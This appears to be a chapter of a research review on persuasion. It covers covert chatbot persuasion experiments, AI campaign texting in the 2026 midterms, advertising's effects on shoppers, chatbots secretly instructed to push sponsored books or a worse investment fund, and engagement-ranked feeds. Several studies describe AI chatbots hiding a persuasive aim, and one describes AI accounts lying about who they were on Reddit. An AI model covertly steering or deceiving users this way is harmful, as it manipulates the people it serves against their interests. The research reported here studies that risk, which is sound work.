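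The gain from testing follows the same formula as the gain from choosing among a chatbot's replies, m × ρ × σ. For the best of five adverts, m is about 1.16. Since σ is about half the average effect, choosing with a perfect test (ρ = 1) would yield an advert about 59% more persuasive than average. If the test results correlated at only 0.5 with the true effects, the gain would be about 30%.

Suppose a campaign has $2 million for television and an average advert wins one net vote for every $200, the figure Hewitt and colleagues use. Showing an average advert would win 10,000 votes. Under their cost assumptions, the campaign could make four more adverts and test all five on 1,000 people each, with another 1,000 as a control group, for about $75,000. If the best one was 30% better than average, spending the remaining money on it would win about 12,500 votes. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations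 suggest that campaigns should spend 10% to 13% of their media budgets on such experiments. The richest campaigns benefit most, because they can show the better advert to more people.

The calculation assumes that an advert that does 30% better than another in a survey also does 30% better on television, even though adverts have much smaller effects there. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* puts the average effect in surveys at about 100 times the effect in the field. Swayable measured support for candidates but not what viewers knew, so its data suggest that testing increases influence but can't show whether the winning adverts left voters worse informed.

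### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a persuasive chatbot in something much closer to ordinary use. They built an assistant that resembled ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For the first four weeks, participants got used to it by doing tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

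- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone.
- Another 1,106 used the assistant without that instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week on any subject. The covert assistant could bring up basic income only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money.

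| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was about as small as the effect of campaign adverts on people's opinions of candidates. The margin of error ran from zero to 0.069 SD. Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point during the eight weeks and no clear sign that one was building.

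One reason was that the topic rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. Even so, only 60% of the group encountered the topic, and the assistant raised it in 3.4% of conversations.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those additional people, its effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, which is about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

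The covert arguments were also much shorter. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Hearing more covert arguments didn't seem to increase persuasion. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

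Timing may account for some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas a covert argument might have come weeks before the survey, and its effect may have partly faded by then. Among people who had given the assistant an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, although these people weren't a random group. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the overt effect would have lasted.

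Some participants noticed the covert persuasion. Those given the persuasive assistant rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them than those given the ordinary assistant rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 SD). They also didn't use the assistant significantly less during the study, when the researchers were paying them to use it.

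Optimising a chatbot for users' approval may work against heavy-handed political persuasion, so a company that wanted to persuade its users more forcefully might have to accept a less popular product. Velez and colleagues used the overt instruction to generate replies to 437 opening messages from users. A reward model that predicts which replies users prefer rated these 0.41 SD lower than the covert replies.

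### When people discuss the topic anyway

An earlier experiment on the same platform shows that covert persuasion can work better when people are reliably exposed to it. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while for others it gave a balanced account.

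The slanted assistant moved views by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.10 SD. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They had not preregistered their analysis, so this result is somewhat less secure than the main one.

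The slanted assistant mostly changed beliefs about harm, including whether scientists agree that social media damages mental health. A chatbot can therefore covertly change what people believe about the evidence, not just their opinions. But research on that damage is mixed, so people who became less sure that scientists agree may have ended up better informed on that point, even though the assistant gave them only one side.

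This kind of influence depends on people raising political subjects themselves, which they rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. Only 0.01% of American conversations included a request for a voting recommendation, while 5.75% were about politics or social issues in general.

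*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also reports an analysis of two collections of chatbot conversations in which 5% to 18% of queries were political. Most of these were requests for facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer were requests for a judgement.

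### Why so little gets through

Felix Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters during the 2026 midterms got replies from only 1.7% of the people it targeted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% kept chatting for an hour or more.

Few people reply to the campaign's texts, and the effect on those who do fades before election day. If the campaign texts 100,000 people, 1,700 reply. Suppose the conversation changes the vote of one in ten of them, or 170 people. If a third of that effect lasts until election day, roughly the share that lasted a month in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the campaign gains 57 voters. The effect is 10 percentage points among people who talked to the chatbot, but less than 0.06 points among everyone the campaign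 texted.

Kalla and Broockman found that contact close to a general election usually has no effect, so campaigns can't keep persuasion from fading just by waiting until then to contact voters. By that point, voters have heard a lot from both sides. A rival's actions may also change an advert's effect. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an advert about a candidate's experience may work differently if her opponent has just attacked her record, so a campaign may need to repeat its tests as the race changes.

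The need to reach people also limits how much money chatbots save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A campaign could therefore persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters for the same money. That advantage is substantial, but much smaller than the low price of a chatbot conversation might suggest. The estimate isn't directly comparable with the $200 per net vote for television, which comes from different research.

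### The 2026 midterms

According to Tadepalli, campaigns in the US midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of the spending. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported just before the election that a growing number of campaigns were also using chatbots to text voters. These chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", was one of the candidates using them.

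Tadepalli finds no sign that any of this had much effect. He argues that if AI adverts had won voters over late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a small one. A four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point advantage, and Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. The spending figure also covers AI-made adverts whether or not campaigns had tested them for persuasiveness, and an AI-generated video is not equivalent to the conversations that persuaded people in experiments.

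Tadepalli also points to covert foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Some campaigns avoided the problem of winning attention by trying to influence the chatbots voters already used. The technology chief of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that supports new candidates, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "more control than they realize" over what chatbots say about them. The effect of these efforts on votes is unknown.

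Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone trying to persuade them. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that some chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. In an audit that Bode and Groome describe, about 92% to 95% of answers about eligibility and when, where and how to vote were accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English. A wrong polling date could stop someone from voting, which is a clearer harm than a change of opinion, but such errors don't show that the developer optimised the chatbot for persuasion.

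### A lasting limit or slow adoption

Tadepalli concludes that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source. Simon also expects AI persuasion to remain limited for the foreseeable future, because it is hard to get people's attention and change their minds. If they are right, better models will do little to increase campaigns' influence.

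Alternatively, campaigns may not have learned to use the technology yet. Advert testing took years to spread. The company Swayable tested adverts in 20% of the closest races for the House of Representatives in 2018 and 56% in 2022, according to Hewitt and colleagues. It says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the "overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. If AI persuasion spreads at a similar pace, the 2026 midterms came too early to show what it can do.

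Researchers may also have underestimated what chatbots can do because their experiments follow ethical rules that a dishonest campaign would ignore. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) discusses a covert study in which researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The study's accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. This shows that AI persuasion can work outside a survey, but people on that forum had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to get their attention first. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and guesses that current AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad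 sense.

Covert persuasion could also be stronger than it was in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. They used software to refine the hidden instruction, but they selected for how often and how naturally the assistant raised basic income, not for how much it changed people's minds, and they didn't retrain the model to be more persuasive. A company with millions of users could select instructions for persuasiveness and retrain its model, although it would need some way to measure users' opinions, and outsiders might notice the slant in the model's answers. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to be even less effective on divisive issues and in prominent elections, where people's views are firmer.

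Slow adoption is a more convincing explanation for assistants that people choose to consult than for messages they never asked for. More campaigns can start sending AI texts without making voters any more willing to reply, and crowded inboxes could make them less willing. But if more people ask chatbots about politics, whoever influences the answers already has their attention. If half of all voters consulted the same assistant and its slant switched 1% of them from one candidate to the other, 0.5% of all votes would switch and the margin between the two candidates would move by one percentage point.

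## Does advertising make buying decisions worse?

Researchers can judge purchases more easily than votes. People disagree about what makes a good vote, but almost everyone would agree that a shopper who pays £45 for a kettle that costs £40 next door has made a mistake. Even so, most research on advertising measures how much adverts sell, not whether buyers chose well.

### Three ways to win a sale

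An advert leads a woman to buy a £40 kettle. It could have done so in any of these ways:

- **It informed her.** She needed a kettle and would have paid £50 for an equally good one, so the advert saved her £10.
- **It changed her tastes.** Her old kettle worked, but the advert made it look shabby. By her old standards she has wasted most of the £40, while by her new ones she has bought something she wants.
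- **It moved her between brands.** She would otherwise have bought a rival's kettle. If that one was just as good and cost the same, the advert made no difference to her. If it cost £35, she lost £5.

The manufacturer's records show one extra sale in each case. The idea that adverts inform people goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1961 study of the effort it takes to search for prices. Galbraith argued that adverts change people's tastes. Hayek's reply, that a learned taste can still be worth having, applies here too. In 1993, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed another possibility, that an advert can add to the pleasure of using a product. If adverts have made a watch a sign of success, its buyer may pay more and also enjoy it more.

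Adverts that only move sales between brands can still cost buyers money. If two kettle makers each spend £2 per kettle on adverts that cancel each other out, they may recover the money through higher prices, and nobody's choice improves.

### How much adverts sell

Television adverts for familiar brands increase sales only slightly. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 brands of packaged goods in the United States. It estimated each brand's advertising elasticity, which is the percentage change in present and future sales when advertising rises by 1%. The median was 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. The mean was 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

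Companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so simply comparing places with more and fewer adverts would exaggerate the effect of advertising. Shapiro and colleagues instead used the chance variation created by how companies buy airtime. Advertisers commit to as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, and fit the rest into whatever slots remain, so the number of adverts a city gets in a given week is partly luck. The researchers allowed for differences between shops, seasons and national trends, and checked whether sales rose when advertising did.

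Earlier reviews of published research put the average elasticity above 0.15, more than six times as high. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly varied the adverts households saw found an elasticity of 0.05 for established products. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that published estimates may be too high because striking results are easier to publish.

At these elasticities, much advertising loses money. For more than 80% of the brands, an extra week's spending cost more than it earned. Only a third of brands did better with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with none, although the estimates are uncertain and the true share could be higher. Shapiro and colleagues think managers may be wrong about what adverts achieve, or may fear for their careers if someone shows that the adverts lose money.

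This is hard to reconcile with the idea that optimisers keep getting better at finding people's weaknesses. But the result concerns the amount of advertising, and improving an advert might raise sales much more than showing it again. Shoppers also know most of these brands already, so adverts for a new product or an unfamiliar company could have larger effects.

### Why advertisers struggle to learn what works

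The return on online advertising is hard to measure precisely, even when advertisers choose at random who sees an advert. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 such experiments by large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment (the profit from a campaign, after paying for it, as a percentage of its cost) was more than 100 percentage points wide.

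Their working paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains the difficulty with a typical retail campaign. It costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer makes 50 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to bring in 17.5 cents of gross profit per person, which means 35 cents of extra sales. Customers spend $7 on average during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75 because most buy nothing and a few spend a lot. If N people see the advert and another N don't, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

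75 × √(2/N) dollars

With a million people in each group, this comes to about 11 cents, which gives a margin of error of about 21 cents either way. Converting that margin into profit and dividing by the 14-cent cost gives a margin of about 74 percentage points on the return. A retailer whose campaign really returned 25% would typically learn only that the return was between −49% and +99%. With 100,000 people in each group, the retailer would fail to detect any effect about three times in four.

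Measuring an advert's effect is even harder when advertisers don't randomise who sees it. An advert that costs half a cent per viewer and earns $30 per sale breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the advertiser targets people who were already one percentage point more likely to buy than those who don't see the advert, that difference is 60 times the break-even effect.

Many advertisers therefore optimise for clicks, as Meta did when it trained its ad writer. Firms also can't easily copy the best campaigns if nobody knows which ones they are, which weakens Akerlof and Shiller's argument that competition rewards exploitation. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar companies in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if competition did little to correct mistakes.

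Competition probably favours exploitative booking pages more strongly than exploitative adverts, so the booking pages may spread faster. The pre-ticked hotel charge, for example, raised revenue by £10 per booking, a change large enough for a company to detect with a small test.

### Small effects on sales and harm to buyers

An advert that persuades very few viewers can still do a lot of harm. If it reaches 60 million people and one in 6,000 buys, it wins 10,000 customers. If each of them spends $100 on a slimming pill that doesn't work, they lose $1 million in total. If the advert had instead told them about a cheaper version of a medicine they already took, the same number of sales would have left them better off.

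Large effects on sales wouldn't prove harm either. Lewis and Rao calculate that American advertising, at roughly $500 per person per year, would have to increase sales by about $3,500 to $5,500 per household to pay for itself. Whether it does is an open question. Even if it did, each advertiser's extra sales could come from its rivals, and households might spend no more in total than they would have without the advertising.

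### People with and without adverts

One way to look for harm is to compare people who see adverts with people who don't. From 2013, Facebook kept adverts out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this to test how much the adverts bothered people. In 2022, the researchers asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would deactivate their accounts for a month in return for between $5 and $100. A random few of those who said yes later received the offer for real, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

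The median user without adverts wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for the month, and the median user with adverts wanted $31.04. The difference could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more, about a tenth of the median amount. Either the adverts bother people very little, or the products people discover through them make up for the annoyance.

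This measures how much people value Facebook, not how well they shop. Someone who bought a poor mattress after seeing an advert there may blame the mattress company, or never find out that better ones cost less, and still want $31 to leave Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that they compared individuals who saw no adverts with others who did, while the rest of the market stayed the same. Prices and the range of products might change if everyone stopped seeing adverts. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta and had a financial interest in it, and a fifth was a Meta employee during the research. Independent researchers could hardly have run the experiment without Meta, but these ties are a reason to want other evidence.

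In *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Consumer Behavior*, Frik, Haviland and Acquisti (2019) gave 212 people 40 minutes in a laboratory to search Google for ten kinds of product, such as headphones, candles and a memory stick, and choose one of each. Half of them used laptops with an ad-blocker. Everyone then had to use their own bank card to buy one of their ten choices, picked at random. They received $25 whatever they spent, so overpaying cost them money.

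In an experiment by Frik and colleagues, blocking adverts had no significant effect on the prices people paid, the time they spent searching or their satisfaction with what they chose. The results ruled out a large benefit from seeing adverts, which counts against the industry's claim that adverts help people find better deals faster, but they showed no evidence of harm either. Because people were told what to shop for, the experiment couldn't detect whether adverts persuade people to buy things they hadn't planned to buy. It also covered only adverts that matched the search or the web page, not those based on a person's browsing history.

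An observational study by Vilma Todri (2020) found that people spent less online after they installed an ad-blocker, and that the drop was larger for brands new to them. The fall in spending doesn't show whether adverts had been introducing these people to products they would have liked or persuading them to buy things they didn't need.

### What targeted adverts offer

Advertisers use browsing histories to decide whom to target, and this can help or hurt the buyer. If a shoe shop knows that one person runs and another hikes, it can show each of them suitable shoes. If it knows that one would pay £90 for shoes and the other only £60, it can steer the first towards a higher price. Economic models differ on the overall effect because they are based on different assumptions about what sellers know and how sellers compete.

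In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (2022), Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti compared the products in targeted adverts with alternatives. They asked 487 people to visit ordinary websites on their own computers and copy the links from adverts they saw. Research assistants then searched Google for competing products. About a week later, the participants rated the advertised products, the competitors and random products from other participants' adverts.

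People were more interested in buying the advertised products than the random ones, mainly because the advertised products were more relevant. But they still weren't very relevant, and the competing products from the search also did better than the random ones. The adverts were more likely than the search results to come from small, unfamiliar sellers, to lead to sellers with poor ratings, and to have higher prices for identical products.

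Paying more to a worse-rated seller for the same item comes close to choosing a dominated option, so this is some of the best evidence that adverts can point people towards bad purchases. But the participants only rated the products, and some would have compared prices before buying. The experiment also can't show that targeting caused this, because it had no untargeted adverts to compare on price and seller quality. Sellers who rank low in search results may have more need to advertise. The results come from a draft, and Schnadower Mustri and colleagues planned a second experiment to check them.

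### A chatbot that sells books

Shoppers can usually tell an advert from the rest of a page, but a chatbot can promote a product in the same sentences that answer a question. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this works. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

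One group used a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results. The others talked to one of four versions of a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version listed sponsored books first but did nothing else to promote them. The other three were instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. Of these three, one came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

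| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after disclosure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

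People who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so moving these books up the search results had almost no effect. The conversation itself also had little effect, since people chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot that only listed them first as with the search engine. Without the instruction to persuade, about 78% of people would have chosen an unsponsored book, and adding it led half of them to choose a sponsored one instead. The five models were about equally effective.

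The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hiding the intent lowered that share by about 20 points, because the chatbot toned down its sales pitch.

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Scores were low mainly because few people suspected anything. Only 22.3% of those who used the ordinary persuading chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

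The chatbots rarely invented facts about books. They praised the sponsored ones, used about 67 more words to describe them and linked them to the shopper's tastes, while adding caveats to the others or describing them flatly. These caveats and flat descriptions were more strongly associated with a sponsored choice than anything the chatbots said in favour of the sponsored books. This works much like the campaign leaflet that lists only successes. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so some shoppers may have been easier to persuade and also invited more of them.

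### Whether the book buyers chose badly

Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference between the groups. If the chatbot had pushed people into books they didn't want, more chatbot users should have taken the dollar. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the shopping experience than search users, but no more confident that the book suited them.

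Next, the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored and let people decide again. In the groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, but only about 35% had kept their book at first, so about one in seven of them changed their minds. Some may have regretted their choice or resented being tricked. Resentment probably explains part of the drop, because the drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

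The experiment shows more clearly that shoppers were steered than that they were harmed. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Someone who asked for a gentle mystery and left with a sponsored thriller may have got a worse match, but the keep-or-cash test showed no sign of this before disclosure. Real sellers don't choose at random what to promote. They might sponsor books that suit the shopper, which would make steering less harmful, or books that sell badly because they are poor, which would make it more harmful.

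The stakes were also low. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book, so many of them can't have cared much which book they picked. They might resist persuasion more when choosing a car.

### Advice that leads to the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with one right answer. Participants decided how many units of play money to invest in each of six periods, and the experiment later converted their final balance into pounds. They then chose between two funds that followed the same index. The first took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. The second took 6 units and 3%. Before any growth in the index, a payment of x is therefore worth

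(x − fixed charge) × (1 − percentage charge)

Someone who invests 80 units gets 78 × 0.91 = 71.0 from the first fund and 74 × 0.97 = 71.8 from the second. Someone who invests 40 gets 34.6 from the first and 33.0 from the second. The index changes both amounts by the same proportion, so the same fund is better whether the market rises or falls. The first fund is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units, and the second for anyone who invests more.

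Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better of two funds. Others discussed the choice with an adviser who was secretly promoting one of the funds.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person paid for success | 80.1% | 48.8% |
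| Financial adviser paid for success | 82.2% | 38.4% |

When the chatbot promoted the better fund, it corrected nearly two thirds of the mistakes that people would have made alone. When it promoted the worse fund, it turned nearly half of the right choices into wrong ones. Honest advice was more effective than misleading advice, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz. The gap between the chatbot and professional advisers is much less certain than the gap between the chatbot and ordinary people, because it was small and only 200 investors had a professional adviser.

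Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew the bank would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose, but knowing this made no significant difference. They didn't know which fund would earn the bonus, so even if they distrusted the advice, they couldn't tell which way to correct for it.

Greubel and colleagues conclude that even people who decide well alone are vulnerable. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did so after a chatbot promoted the other one. These people may have been less expert than they appear, because many of them may have simply picked the fund with the lower percentage charge. That rule gives the right answer for large investments and the wrong one for small ones, and only 28.1% of people who invested less chose well without advice. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised that share to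 between 74% and 86%.

A wrong choice at 80 units cost only about 1% of the final value, so people had little reason to do the calculation. Real fees add up over much longer periods. An extra charge of half a percentage point a year reduces the value of a lump-sum investment after 30 years by about 14%, and the investor may never notice.

### Purchases that break the buyer's own budget

The trial of 233 people by Sabour and colleagues also covered shopping. Participants imagined being a customer with stated needs and a maximum budget who wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. They rated four unbranded options before and after talking to an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. One option met the customer's needs. Another looked like a scam, offering attractive terms on a product that didn't exist. A third had needless features and cost more than the budget, and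 the last was cheap at first but required a subscription that eventually took the total over budget.

People's odds of rating the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the steering assistant as with a neutral one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of people preferred the promoted option with a neutral assistant, about 57% would with the steering assistant. For purchases, the odds were 8.0 times as high as with a neutral assistant when the steering assistant also had a list of psychological tactics, but there was no clear evidence across the whole trial that the tactics strengthened the steering.

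Choosing an over-budget tracker is a mistake by the imagined customer's own standards, so it is better evidence of bad decisions than a change in book choices. But Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the situations were hypothetical and the stakes low. The fund experiment is stronger on both counts because its participants chose with real, though small, sums of money.

### Objectives and stronger optimisation

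The fund experiment also clearly supports the view that the objective matters most. When the researchers asked the same model, GPT-5 mini, to find the better fund without promoting either, it succeeded in 99% of trials. It misled people because it was instructed to. Herweg drew this conclusion in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), saying that the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it are what matter in the end.

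None of these experiments compared weaker with stronger optimisation. The chatbots that sold books and funds had instructions but no training on thousands of past sales. A company could train a chatbot this way quite easily, because it would avoid much of the measurement problem that Lewis and Rao describe. About 25 shoppers in each group are enough to detect the difference between 22% and 61% choosing a sponsored book. Two versions of a sales pitch would differ by much less, but detecting even a gap of 5 percentage points would take only about 1,500 shoppers per version, whereas a retailer needs millions to test a display advert. Such a test would show the company which pitch sold more books, but not whether the buyers were glad to have them.

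## Do feeds and apps built for engagement give users what they want on reflection?

When people buy something, having to pay gives them a moment to ask whether it is worth it. People spend time on feeds a few minutes at once, without a similar moment to decide, and the platform counts those minutes as success. For *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2026), Chen, Fu and colleagues posed as teenagers on 17 of the most widely used platforms in the European Union and found 63 kinds of design that prolong use. These designs entice people with rewards or curiosity, put social pressure on them to respond, lull them into carrying on, or make it hard to leave. The list doesn't show whether users are glad of these designs. To find that out, researchers have to compare what people do on a platform with what they would choose on reflection.

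### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared posts selected by Twitter's algorithm with chronological posts for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the posts in random order. The chronological posts are a useful baseline because they reflect people's choices about whom to follow.

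The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD), and the gap was larger among political posts (0.75 SD). They also contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD).

Participants also said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they rated its political posts lower (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the extra time came with almost no improvement in how much people wanted the posts. Both differences in ratings are small, and the first counts against the idea that engagement ranking serves users badly in general.

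*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values, such as caring and tradition, of 715 American X users with those expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed broadly fitted their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, however, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to go against users' values (−0.15), especially for Democrats (−0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans). Replies may explain part of this mismatch.

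People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they showed almost no such tendency when replying. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but Twitter's published formula gave them far more weight than likes. Someone who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore get more of them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on participants' own likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people.

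### The cost of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it, then kept the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly twenty posts. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the user's political opponents, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

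A feed can show people what they say they want and still make it harder for them to find out when they are wrong. Someone may want both a pleasant evening and a fair account of a political argument, and asking her about one post at a time may measure the first wish better than the second.

This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of those that didn't express hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side. The simulation also had few posts to choose from, and Twitter had already selected about half of them for engagement, so polite posts from the other side may have been scarce.

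*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults who arranged their own news feeds saw about as much from the other side as they would have in a feed that maximised engagement. In other respects, their feeds differed from the engagement-maximising feed even more than randomly ordered feeds did.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

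In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied how a feed affects people over time, which ratings of individual posts can't show. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About three quarters had previously been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

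| Outcome | Effect of switching on (SD) | Effect of switching off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically reliable except the one on wellbeing, and none of the effects of switching off are. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties. Engagement rose without a detectable change in wellbeing, but a general measure of life satisfaction could easily miss small benefits or harms.

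The algorithm reduced news organisations' posts from about 27% of the feed to 11%, and showed more conservative posts and more posts from political activists. This could have left people worse informed, but Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions, not knowledge, and a voter who gives immigration a higher priority hasn't necessarily made a mistake. It is unclear how much of the conservative slant came from optimising for engagement, because a platform's algorithm can also reflect its owner's preferences.

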